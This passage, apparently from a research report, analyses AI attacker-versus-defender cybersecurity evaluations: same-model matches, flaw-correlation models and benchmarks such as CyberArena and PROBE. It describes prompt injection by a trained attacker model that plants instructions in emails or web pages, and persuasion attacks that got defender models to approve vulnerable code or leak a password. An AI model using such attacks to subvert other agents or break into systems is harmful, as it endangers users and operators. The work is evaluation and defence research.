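The attributed rate isn't enough alone either, because a defense may block an attack that the chatbot would have refused anyway. ACEA therefore shows the chatbot each blocked message and scores the reply without delivering it. This gives each round its own no-defender baseline, unless the defense rewrites the message. But every round contains an attack, so a filter that refused all messages, including those from ordinary users, would still score 100% on both measures. The firewalls that made every server unreachable benefited from the same kind of gap in the scoring.

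### Checking what stopped the attack

In a network exercise, an experimenter can't let a blocked attack continue to see what would have happened, because the attacker's next steps depend on what it encounters. Instead, the experimenter can run the exercise many times with and without a defender, keeping the attacker, time limit and network the same. If the attacker won 80% of undefended runs and 40% of defended ones, the experimenter would need roughly 25 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference. Sessions last many hours, which helps explain why researchers have done so few.

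Recording the defender's actions can help explain each result. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) did this in 18 trials on a small simulated company network. Its AI agents examined network records and proposed connections to block, and ordinary software checked each proposal before acting on it. In 13 trials, the software applied a block and the attack ended. In four, it rejected the agent's report because the format was wrong, and in one the agent chose not to act. Barbieri and colleagues argue that people running a defense need "more than a containment flag", since a badly formatted report and an error of judgment need different fixes.

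An attack recorded as blocked might have failed anyway. To test this, an experimenter could restore the network to its original state, apply all of the defender's changes except one and run the attack again repeatedly. If attackers then got in much more often, the omitted change was probably important. Simulated users should also try to log in, send email and open web pages throughout, to check that the defense left these services working.

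Failed attacks can also be ambiguous. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for services that test AI agents by attacking them, addresses this problem. If a service finds no violation, the agent may have resisted the attack, or the service may never have tried the agent's weak point. Runs without a defender help by showing whether the attacker can find a way in at all.

AISI already has many results from attacks on its undefended simulated networks. As of July 2026, these networks had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Adding all three at once would make the exercises more realistic, but adding them one at a time would show how much of any fall in the attacker's success came from the AI defender.

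## Shared blind spots and equal progress on both sides

An attack can also fail because neither side found the flaw that would have let the attacker in. This is a particular risk in a same-model match, because two copies of a model tend to overlook the same flaws. The match then counts as a successful defense, although a different attacker might have found the flaw and broken in.

### The chance that only the attacker finds a flaw

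Suppose a system has a flaw, each side finds it with probability p, and the defender fixes whatever it finds in time. The attacker has an opening only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it. If the two searches are independent, the chance of this is

p(1 − p)

The chance is small when both sides search badly, because the attacker rarely finds the flaw. It is also small when both search very well, because the defender rarely misses it. It peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. With ten such flaws, the chance of at least one opening is

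1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

Two copies of one model are unlikely to search independently. Let ρ be the correlation between their finds, which is 0 if the searches are independent and 1 if both copies always find and miss the same flaws. The chance that both find a given flaw is then p² + ρp(1 − p). Subtracting this from p, the chance that the attacker finds it, leaves

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | At least one opening in ten flaws, independent searches | The same with ρ = 0.5 |
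|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 5% |

With perfect correlation, the chance of an opening is zero at every skill level, however many flaws the system has. Two copies that both missed a whole class of flaws would produce a long run of successful defenses, but anyone who knew about that class could still easily break into the system.

If the attacker and defender run on different models and search independently, the chance that a given flaw gives the attacker an opening is p_A(1 − p_D), where p_A and p_D are their chances of finding the flaw. If p_A is 0.9 and p_D is 0.5, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of at least one opening in ten flaws. If the models swap roles, the chance falls to 40%. Two copies of the same model can also have different chances of finding a flaw, because the defender usually sees the system from the inside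 and the attacker from the outside.

### How growing investment shifts the balance

The same curve lies behind an argument about investment that came up earlier. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, considered what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding zero days, flaws that a program's developers and users do not know about. Their formula for the number of zero days an attacker can expect to acquire is

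min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here N is the number of flaws in the system, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in units that each find one flaw on average. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. If both sides make the same effort and each finds a share p of the flaws, the formula becomes N × p(1 − p).

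In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side spends one unit of effort and 2.5 when each spends five. The number falls back to 0.9 at nine units each and to zero at ten. Increasing investment on both sides therefore favors attack at first and then defense.

The formula also gives the offense-defense balance in terms of the attacker's effort relative to the defender's. Suppose the attacker wants one zero day on average. If the defender spends one unit of effort, the attacker needs about 1.1 units. If the defender spends five, the attacker needs only two, or 40% as much. If the defender spends nine, the attacker needs ten, and if the defender spends more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

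Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can hold the whole border. The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. They doubt this is possible in missile defense, for example, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

Their formula for zero days rests on three simplifying assumptions:

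- The flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other side finds.
- No new flaws appear during the period.
- The number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left.

They report that relaxing the first and third assumptions within reason does not remove the rise and fall. Correlated finds help the defender, as in the table above.

### Why equal progress can still change the balance

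In this model, both sides are equally good at finding flaws, but the balance between them still shifts as AI improves. If better AI raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides, the chance of at least one opening in ten flaws rises from 61% to 94%. It falls to 9% if p then reaches 0.99. So even if defensive skill keeps pace with offensive skill, as some supporters of same-model matches predict, attackers could still gain a great deal for a while.

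This also means that a single same-model result can't show whether better models will make attack easier or harder. A success rate of 61% could come from a weak model at p = 0.1, whose successors will make attack easier, or from a strong one at p = 0.9, whose successors will make it harder. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by planting known flaws in the system and recording how many each side finds. In the log-odds formula used earlier, equal gains in attack and defense cancel out, so the formula can't represent this reversal unless the setting effect changes with the models' skill.

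Current models could be on either side of the peak, depending on how much code they have to search. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the code changes that had introduced 265 real vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models could read the rest of the code but had no description of the flaw. The best four, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 sol, each correctly explained 74% to 78% of the vulnerabilities.

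Searching a whole project is much harder. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then audited the old code. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, at 20.8% of those bugs. Most of the 2,457 bugs were not security flaws, and the two studies did not test the same models, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that better models may already favor defenders who check each change before release, but may favor attackers for some time in large bodies of old code.

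### What breaks the model

Firms that do not invest in finding flaws never reach the later phase that favors defense. Even for firms that do invest, three things can delay or prevent it.

#### New flaws

Murphy and Stone point out that systems rarely stay the same. New features and suppliers' updates bring new flaws, and even a security fix can introduce one. Suppose a firm's software gains ten flaws a month and each side independently finds 90% of them. The attacker can then expect to find an average of 0.9 flaws a month that the defender missed, as long as this continues. Defense wins in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than developers add them, a condition Garfinkel and Dafoe also give.

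Defenders have an advantage with new code because they can search it before anyone else sees it. But different programs may share the same flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that three AI models had written to the same instructions and found only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one model. An attacker who learns to exploit one such program may be able to exploit many others.

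#### Slow patching

The derivation assumed that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share f of them in time, the chance of an opening with independent searches becomes

p(1 − fp)

When the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds in time (f ≤ 0.5), better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Fixing 80% in time still leaves a large risk when the models are strong. At p = 0.99, the chance of at least one opening in ten flaws is about 90%, compared with 9% if the defender fixes everything it finds in time.

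Shared blind spots offer little protection. If both copies find exactly the same flaws, the chance that any given flaw leaves an opening is p(1 − f), because the attacker can use any flaw they both find that the defender has not yet fixed. With the same figures, the chance of at least one opening across ten flaws is still 89%.

The backlog of bugs may be very large. A panel of AI judges checked findings from the models in *PROBE* and confirmed about 85% of them as real bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the real ones would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace. Maintainers presumably fix serious security flaws sooner, and they did not know about many of these bugs. But if AI finds bugs much faster than people fix them, f will fall as p rises.

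AI can write some of the repairs, but here too models tend to fail on the same vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities. Only two were patched by one model and missed by all the others. A defender whose model can't repair a flaw might therefore get little help from switching to another of similar ability.

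#### A long tail of obscure flaws

A program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, but there may be too many for the defender to come close to finding them all. Paina and colleagues found that repeated audits behaved as if there were a stable core of bugs that most runs report and an endless supply of rare ones. Extra effort also brought diminishing returns. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased the cost of its audits more than fourfold, from $276 to $1,185, but increased the share of maintainer-fixed bugs they found from 11.4% to only 20.8%.

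Suppose a program has ten obvious flaws that each side finds with probability 0.9 and a thousand obscure ones that each side finds with probability 0.01. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 obvious flaws and 9.9 obscure ones that the defender misses. If better models raise the probability of finding each obscure flaw to 0.05, the 9.9 rises to about 48. Defenders could be close to finding every obvious flaw while their overall position got worse.

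### How often two searches find the same flaw

Before AI, researchers argued about how often two people find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, claimed in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too, so defensive searching does little to reduce an attacker's supply of zero days. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated study of the question, published by RAND in 2017, supported his claim but was not conclusive. They suggested that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders, and that someone should measure this.

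*PROBE* ran the same model repeatedly on the same code and measured how much the findings overlapped. On average, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, repeated 57% of another run's findings, and one run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 repeated 63%. If one run were the attacker and the other the defender, the defender would miss roughly 40% of what the attacker found.

This is far from perfect correlation, but even further from independence. Luna found about 8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. If that rate held for all bugs and its runs were independent, each run would miss about 92% of the bugs another run found.

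The overlap between two runs of the same model varies a lot from model to model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran a security scan twice in each of 24 configurations and counted confirmed flaws. Both runs found between 35% and 83% of the flaws that either found, depending on the model. If the two runs found equal numbers, each missed between 9% and 48% of the other's finds. When the same model attacks and defends, the attacker could therefore find far fewer flaws that the defender missed if the model is very consistent than if it is equally skilled but erratic.

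It also varies with the kind of finding. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) repeated each scan of some JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that Claude shared with Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings that models reported, 80 appeared in only one. Some of those may have been false alarms, and Snyk sells the scanner that served as the reference. But the split resembles the stable core and long tail in *PROBE*, so two copies of a model may agree about the obvious flaws but differ about the obscure ones.

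In all these studies, both runs read the same source code with the same instructions. In a live match, the defender might be reading configuration files while the attacker probes a login page, so the overlap would probably be smaller.

### Are the blind spots peculiar to one model?

Some of the overlap between the flaws each side finds comes from the flaws themselves. Suppose half of a program's flaws are so obvious that every search finds them, and the other half are so obscure that no search does. The attacker then never finds a flaw that the defender missed, even if the two sides use unrelated models.

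Different models miss many of the same flaws. In the study of code changes by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. The cause might be that these flaws are hard, that the models learned from similar data, or that the AI judge was too strict about what counted as a correct explanation. In 68% of misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. One change to curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All three GPT models called this a logic error, and four of the other five models called it a memory leak.

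Shared blind spots also matter when one model is stronger than the other. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the vulnerabilities and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found 148. If their searches had been independent, we would expect the newer model to find about 89 that the older one missed, and the older one to find about 35 that the newer one missed. The actual numbers were 58 and 4. Shared blind spots left both models with fewer flaws to exploit as attackers, and left the older model with almost none. In this test, a defender one generation ahead would have missed only 4 of the flaws its attacker found, while a defender one generation behind would have missed 58.

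Models of similar strength find some of the vulnerabilities that the others miss. Grok 4.6, the best model in the study, missed 58 vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 sol or GLM 5.3 found 31 of them. This does not prove that Grok had a blind spot for those 31, because each model had only one attempt and Grok might have found some of them on a second.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by comparing repeated runs of one model with single runs of several models. They tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 publicly reported flaws that AISLE, their own company, had discovered with AI. Four runs of the best model together found 65 of the flaws. One run from each of the best four models together found 68 on average, even though the other three were weaker. Using different models helped, but most of the benefit came from searching more than once.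 For finding flaws in code, a second copy of the same model may therefore be almost as dangerous an attacker as a different model of similar strength.

People differ from AI models more than the models differ from one another. For a typical type of bug in *PROBE*, one run of Luna was 6.3 times as likely to find a bug that another run had found as one that a maintainer had fixed. The models reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kinds of input. An AI attacker may therefore find many vulnerabilities in code that only people have checked. A same-model match would not reveal them, because an AI defender has checked the code too.

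### Correlated errors outside security

Studies of other tasks also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

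*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

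However, the amount of agreement depends on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a score that is high when two models often give the same wrong answer to hard science questions. Across four example pairs, the score ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

If errors in security work also become more correlated as models improve, ρ will rise along with p, and openings will become rare sooner than the independent formula predicts. This is only a guess, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while an attacker's openings depend on how often one model finds a flaw that the other overlooks.

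### When a model tries to fool itself

Shared habits might matter in a different way when the attacker has to persuade the defender. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this kind of attack on the decisions of AI assistants, not on computer networks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to write something that would make the defender break a rule. It could learn from the defender's earlier replies, but the defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones.

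In one scenario, the defender reviewed vulnerable code while the attacker argued for approval, and the attacker won if the defender approved the code. Jain and colleagues ran this scenario with Opus as the attacker and two versions of the defender's instructions. The first described only the task. The second added a paragraph warning that later additions, such as an appendix or an outside certification, might be planted, and telling the defender to trust the main text if the two conflicted.

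| Defender | Opus's wins, basic instructions | Opus's wins, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

One possible explanation is that Opus struggles to invent an argument that would fool another copy of Opus. If so, same-model matches would make persuasion attacks look harder than they are.

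A simpler explanation is that Opus was the best code reviewer of the three. In separate trials, five per pairing, GPT-5.4 and Gemini attacked Opus in the same scenario and lost all ten. Opus won three of its five attacks on itself. If Opus's difficulty came from facing its own copy, the other two attackers should have done better than Opus, but they did worse. This evidence is limited because both were also weaker attackers against the other defenders in this scenario.

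Some of the attackers' wins may also have been false. An attacker could submit a repaired version of the code, and the scoring counted its approval as a win even though a good reviewer should approve such code. When Jain and colleagues excluded approvals whose wording mentioned repairs, the total under the basic instructions fell by 20 wins across the six scenarios. They designed the exclusion for the code-review scenario, which had 33 wins in all. The true gap between Opus and the other defenders could therefore be much smaller than 3 against 15.

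Another scenario had the opposite result. The defender was a coding assistant that could see a previous user's password and had to keep it secret. With Opus attacking under the basic instructions, the Opus defender leaked the password in 12 of 15 trials, GPT-5.4 in 4 and Gemini in 2. In one case, the Opus defender refused to share any credentials, then printed the password while explaining how to encode special characters. In a larger set of trials, Gemini and Opus each got the Opus defender to leak the password in 13 of 20, so the Opus defender seems to be weak whichever model attacks it.

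The full set of 945 trials allows a fairer comparison. Each of the three models attacked and defended equally often within both the same-model and the mixed pairings, so differences in overall strength should roughly cancel out. Attackers won 46 of 315 same-model trials (14.6%) and 62 of 630 mixed ones (9.8%). If anything, attackers did better against copies of themselves, perhaps because a model tends to write arguments that it would find convincing. But 24 of the 46 same-model wins came from Gemini attacking itself, and 19 of those came from just four scenarios, so the difference may not hold up in other tests.

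Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attacks, word for word, against all three defenders. The attacks worked again in 67% of attempts on the model they had beaten before, but in only 12% of attempts on the other two. Weaknesses to persuasion therefore seem much more specific to each model than the flaws that models overlook in code.

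## Whether same-model results predict matches between different models

Same-model results alone can't predict how often attacks will succeed when attackers and defenders use different models. Take two invented models, one strong and one weak, with these rates of successful attack:

| Attacker | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 80% |
| Weak | 10% | 40% |

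When either model plays itself, 40% of attacks succeed. A researcher who ran only those matches would conclude that defenders have a modest advantage, whichever model people use.

Suppose that 30% of attackers use the strong model and that attackers choose targets at random. If 20% of defenders use the strong model, strong attackers succeed 72% of the time (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%) and weak ones 34%, so about 45% of all attacks succeed. If 80% of defenders use it, those rates fall to 48% and 16%, and the overall rate falls to about 26%, even though the same-model results are unchanged.

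Real attackers often look for easy targets. If every attacker could find a weak defender, 52% of attacks would succeed in both worlds, and the spread of strong defenders would not help the firms without one. Predicting the overall success rate therefore requires knowing who has which model and who attacks whom, as well as the two mixed results in the table.

A copy of the defending model may also be a weaker attacker than another company's model. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 beat an AI code reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% of attempts, while no closed model, including Sonnet 5, succeeded more than 11% of the time.

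### What same-model results do fix

Same-model results still tell us something about mixed matches if the log-odds formula used earlier is right. In that formula, the log-odds of a successful attack are the attacker's skill a, minus the defender's skill d, plus the setting effect e. For two models, the log-odds of the two mixed matches then add up to the same total as those of the two same-model matches:

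(a₁ − d₂ + e) + (a₂ − d₁ + e) = (a₁ − d₁ + e) + (a₂ − d₂ + e)

The same-model results determine the midpoint between the two mixed results on the log-odds scale, but not how far apart they are. If attacks succeed 40% of the time in both same-model matches, the mixed results could be 80% and 10%, as in the table, but they could also be 60% and 23%, or 95% and 2%. An experimenter who measures one mixed result can use the formula to calculate the other.

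The formula could save a lot of testing when there are many models. Twelve models make 144 pairings of attacker and defender, and the formula could predict all of them from the 12 same-model results and 11 mixed ones, in which one model defends against each of the others.

But the formula assumes that a model has one level of skill in each role, whoever the opponent is, and this can be false. For example, a machine might have two flaws, one in its website and one in its database. If model A always finds only the website flaw and model B always finds only the database flaw, every attack fails when either model plays itself, because the defender closes the only flaw the attacker knows about. When the two models play each other, the attacker always finds the flaw the defender left open, so every attack succeeds.

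The example is extreme, since different models miss many of the same flaws. But this kind of specialization could make same-model results misleading even when two models are equally strong overall.

### CyberArena

A much larger set of mixed matches comes from CyberArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions published in October 2026. Its 12 entrants, each a model paired with a harness, played 466 valid matches, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from 机器之心, the Chinese technology site known in English as Synced.

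The matches followed the symmetric format, with both entrants attacking and defending at once over three 20-minute rounds. The platform planted new flags at the start of each round, but patches stayed in place. Software checked that each service still worked, so an entrant that shut its service down or blocked all traffic lost points. The score gave equal weight to capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own and keeping the service available. Of the 40 tasks, 26 used publicly known flaws in real open-source software and 14 came from past hacking competitions.

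The researchers also tested some models on undefended targets, allowing two attempts at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 tasks. In matches on those 30 tasks against opponents that could patch, their third-round capture rates were only 52%, 37% and 35%.

Three attackers that scored equally well on these tasks without a defender were therefore up to 17 points apart when they faced one. Patching probably explains much of the fall from 100%, but the agents were also defending their own services and had less time for the attack. The rates are also averages over different opponents. The researchers chose pairings partly by how much each would improve the ranking, so the three attackers may not have faced equally strong defenders.

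#### Patching speed

GPT-5.6 Sol was the fastest at patching, with a median time to first patch of 2.3 minutes in the opening round, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other entrants. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others.

机器之心 describes one match in which this speed mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2 minutes. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it waited to install all three fixes together, which it did after 18.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored in every round, and Opus 4.8 never captured a flag.

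If GPT-5.6 Sol had played a copy of itself at those speeds, its attack would have beaten the patch by half a minute. Its attack beat Opus 4.8's patch by 18 minutes. A slightly faster defender could have reversed the same-model result without changing the one against Opus 4.8. The researchers picked this single match as an example, so it doesn't show how often half a minute decides the outcome.

#### The missing same-model matches

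机器之心 mentions no same-model matches in CyberArena, so the results don't directly show how well such matches would have predicted those between different models. However, the researchers estimated each entrant's attack and defense skills separately, adjusting for task difficulty and other differences between matches. Estimates like these imply how often each entrant should succeed against itself.

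Three models are enough to show how this works. Write L₁₂ for the log-odds that model 1 succeeds when it attacks model 2. Under the simple formula,

L₁₁ = L₁₂ + L₃₁ − L₃₂

so three mixed results predict how model 1 would do against itself. Running each entrant against its own copy would test that prediction. If attacks succeeded much less often than predicted, shared blind spots would be one likely reason.

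### What a correlation between attack and defense implies

Entrants that attacked well in CyberArena usually also defended well. The correlation between attack and defense performance was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only 12 entrants, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.96, but even 0.54 would be a fairly strong correlation.

This is better evidence that attack and defense skills are correlated than supporters of same-model matches had before. It also helps explain why those matches can hide large differences between models. If models that are better at attack are usually better at defense by about the same amount, strong and weak models will get similar results against themselves, as they did in the table at the start of this section.

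A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Assume that attack skill and defense skill vary equally from model to model, with a correlation of 0.85. The log-odds of success would then vary about 2.6 times as much between mixed matches as between same-model ones, because

√(1 / (1 − 0.85)) ≈ 2.6

The stronger the correlation, the less a same-model result reveals about what happens when one side gets a better model.

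Attack skill can also grow faster than defense skill even when the two are highly correlated. If every model's defense skill were exactly half its attack skill, the correlation would be 1, but the role gap would grow as models improved. The gap would be 1 point for a model with 2 points of attack skill and 5 points for a model with 10.

Individual models can also depart from the pattern. For example, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended some simulated networks as well as Opus 4.6 did. In CyberArena, entrants that were unusually good at attacking one kind of flaw were not necessarily good at defending against it, except on cryptography tasks. The log-odds formula is unreliable when models specialize in this way.

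### Earlier mixed matches

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, published in October 2025, had already reported small-scale matches between different models. Alias Robotics played its own model, alias1, against two others on ten machines it had built, and ran every agent in its CAI harness.

| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

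These results are weak evidence of which model was best. A fair coin tossed six times splits 4 to 2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time, and five decisive matches can't split more evenly than 3 to 2. Successful attacks were rare, and teams often damaged or stopped their own services.

Sonnet 4 played itself in the 23 Hack The Box matches and drew 12 of them (52%). It also drew half of its matches with alias1. These results aren't a fair comparison of same-model and mixed matches, because the two sets had different machines, time limits and scoring rules. Similar shares of draws also don't mean that attacks succeeded equally often. A fair comparison would use the same machines for both kinds of match and record how often each attack succeeded.

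CAIBench also set alias1 in CAI against four other models in their own harnesses, including GPT-5-Codex in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. These matches used only the two easiest machines. The paper concludes that the harness has a critical effect on the result. That may well be true, but the model changed along with the harness in every matchup, so these matches can't show which was responsible. The paper's claim that alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent is also generous, because it compares alias1's best scores from four matchups with what each opponent scored in one.

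GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 are well behind the models in CyberArena, so CAIBench is now mainly useful as an early example of the method. The Zero Energy tests showed that even CyberArena's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now well behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the same base model can have different skill

The case for same-model matches is based on the assumption that two copies of a model are equally capable. This is a reasonable starting point, but differences in the harness or further training can make one copy more capable than the other.

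The harness seems to have mattered a lot in one example from Tencent (2026). Tencent's security system, Atuin, used the model GLM-5.1 to solve 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.1, had reported a score of 68.7% with Claude Code as the harness. Tencent was promoting its own product, and the two companies ran their tests separately, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

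The better harness may have multiplied the odds of success on CyberGym by about 2.4. In a same-model match where half of all attacks succeed, giving only the attacker an advantage of that size would raise its success rate to about 71%. This is only an illustration, because CyberGym has no live defender. But two companies that both say they use GLM-5.1 could be far from evenly matched.

CyberArena therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, although some of its comparisons keep the harness fixed. In Claude Code, for instance, Opus 5 scored 8.8 points higher than Opus 4.8. A same-model match can avoid differences between harnesses by using the same one for both roles, but the result would apply only to that harness. Someone who downloads the model and builds a better harness could get much better results.

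#### Further training

Training can change a model's skill even more. In a 2026 Stanford project, two students trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to attack and defend a network of four vulnerable machines. The attacker and defender trained against each other, each earning rewards for progress in its own role. The trained attacker stole login credentials in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the untrained version. It captured a user flag in 21%, compared with 2%.

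Both attackers started from the same downloadable model, so an experimenter who matched the two sides only by model name could have paired them as equals. The evidence comes from one training run on a network with many deliberate weaknesses, so the improvement may differ in size on other targets. A second trained program chose which machine to attack and with which tool, so the language model did not produce the whole gain.

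The project measured the defender differently, by the share of its commands that ran properly, which rose from 51% to 76%. That share doesn't measure how many attacks the defender stopped, so the two sets of figures can't show whether training helped attack more than defense.

OpenAI trained a much larger specialized attacker in July 2026. *GPT-Red* describes a model that started from GPT-5.5's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and learned to attack other language models. The model mainly uses prompt injection, planting instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

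OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tests in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data. It ran each attacker three times in the same harness. They did about equally well on the easier tests, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks. A match between two copies of GPT-5.5 would have underestimated what the same weights could do as an attacker after further training.

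This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can train them further. With a closed model, the developer largely controls who gets a specialized version.

### Attacks that work against only some opponents

In OpenAI's early experiments with GPT-Red, training the attacker against a single defender often led it to settle on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

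In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defender models with fixed weights. The researchers then took the attacks it had found against each model and tried them on the other eight. Some, but not all, worked on several models. This agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful attacks on AI assistants.

An attacker trained only against its own copy could do very well in a same-model match and much worse against other models. Ordinary same-model matches carry less of this risk because nobody trains the models between rounds. Attacks on networks may also transfer better from one defender to another than prompt injection does. Prompt injection depends on how a particular model reads and follows text, but an unpatched web server is open to any attacker who finds the flaw, whichever model was supposed to fix it.

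Tests of simpler AI agents on simulated networks suggest that the choice of opponent matters there too. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested several defenders against an attacker they had not faced before, which had learned by trial and error. All of them scored much worse than against the simulator's standard attackers, possibly because the new attacker tended to take a shorter route through software vulnerabilities, which gave defenders fewer chances to detect it. The defender that did best against the standard attackers also did best against the new one. These agents are not language models, so the size of the effect may not apply to contests between Claude and GPT, but a defense score still means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used.

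A match's result can depend on the target software as well as the opponent. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well AI agents exploited and repaired vulnerable software in five test environments. Whether they were better at attack or repair depended on the environment, the agent and the type of weakness. A same-model match on one kind of software may therefore fail to predict even the same model's results on another.

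## What same-model matches can still show

Same-model matches are most useful for measuring the effect of a change. Each result still combines the setting effect and the role gap, but this matters less for comparing results before and after the change.

### Changing one condition for one side

The January 2026 *Cybersecurity AI* study used this design. Every agent ran on alias1, and the researchers varied which agents received advice from a method called Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR):

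1. After about 80 tool calls, a language model reads an agent's log and draws a map of possible attack routes.
2. A program treats the map as a game, in which an attacker moves toward a target while a defender inspects one point at a time, and calculates a good strategy for each.
3. A language model turns the strategies into a short digest, which the software adds to the agent's instructions.

Teams of one attacker and one defender played in the symmetric format on two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, both rated "very easy". According to the study, each pairing played 25 matches per machine. With 25 matches, every percentage would be a multiple of 4, but the published percentages fit totals of 17 to 22. The table gives the wins and losses those totals imply, excluding ties.

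| Who received guidance | Opponent | Cowsay | Pingpong | Both machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | Unguided team | 7–9 | 4–5 | 11–14 |
| Defender only | Unguided team | 12–6 | 5–3 | 17–9 |
| Both, with separate maps | Unguided team | 9–4 | 3–7 | 12–11 |
| Both, with one shared map | Unguided team | 8–7 | 11–6 | 19–13 |
| Both, with one shared map | Both, with separate maps | 11–3 | 9–3 | 20–6 |

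Wins are informative here because the two teams differ. Without the guidance, each team should win half of the decisive matches, so any reliable departure from half is due to the guidance.

The data are too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that guidance helps a defender a great deal and does little for an attacker alone. A fair coin would split 26 tosses at least as unevenly as 17–9 about 17% of the time, and 11–14 is close to even. The abstract's claim that teams with a shared map beat unguided ones by "roughly 2:1" depends on the Pingpong results, since the record on Cowsay was 8–7.

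The best evidence is that a shared map beat separate maps 20–6. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. But agents that shared a map also shared their context, meaning what each had seen and done. No unguided team shared its context, so the benefit may have come from better communication rather than game theory.

A team's win also doesn't show which role improved, because a guided defender might have stopped more attacks or just kept its service running better.

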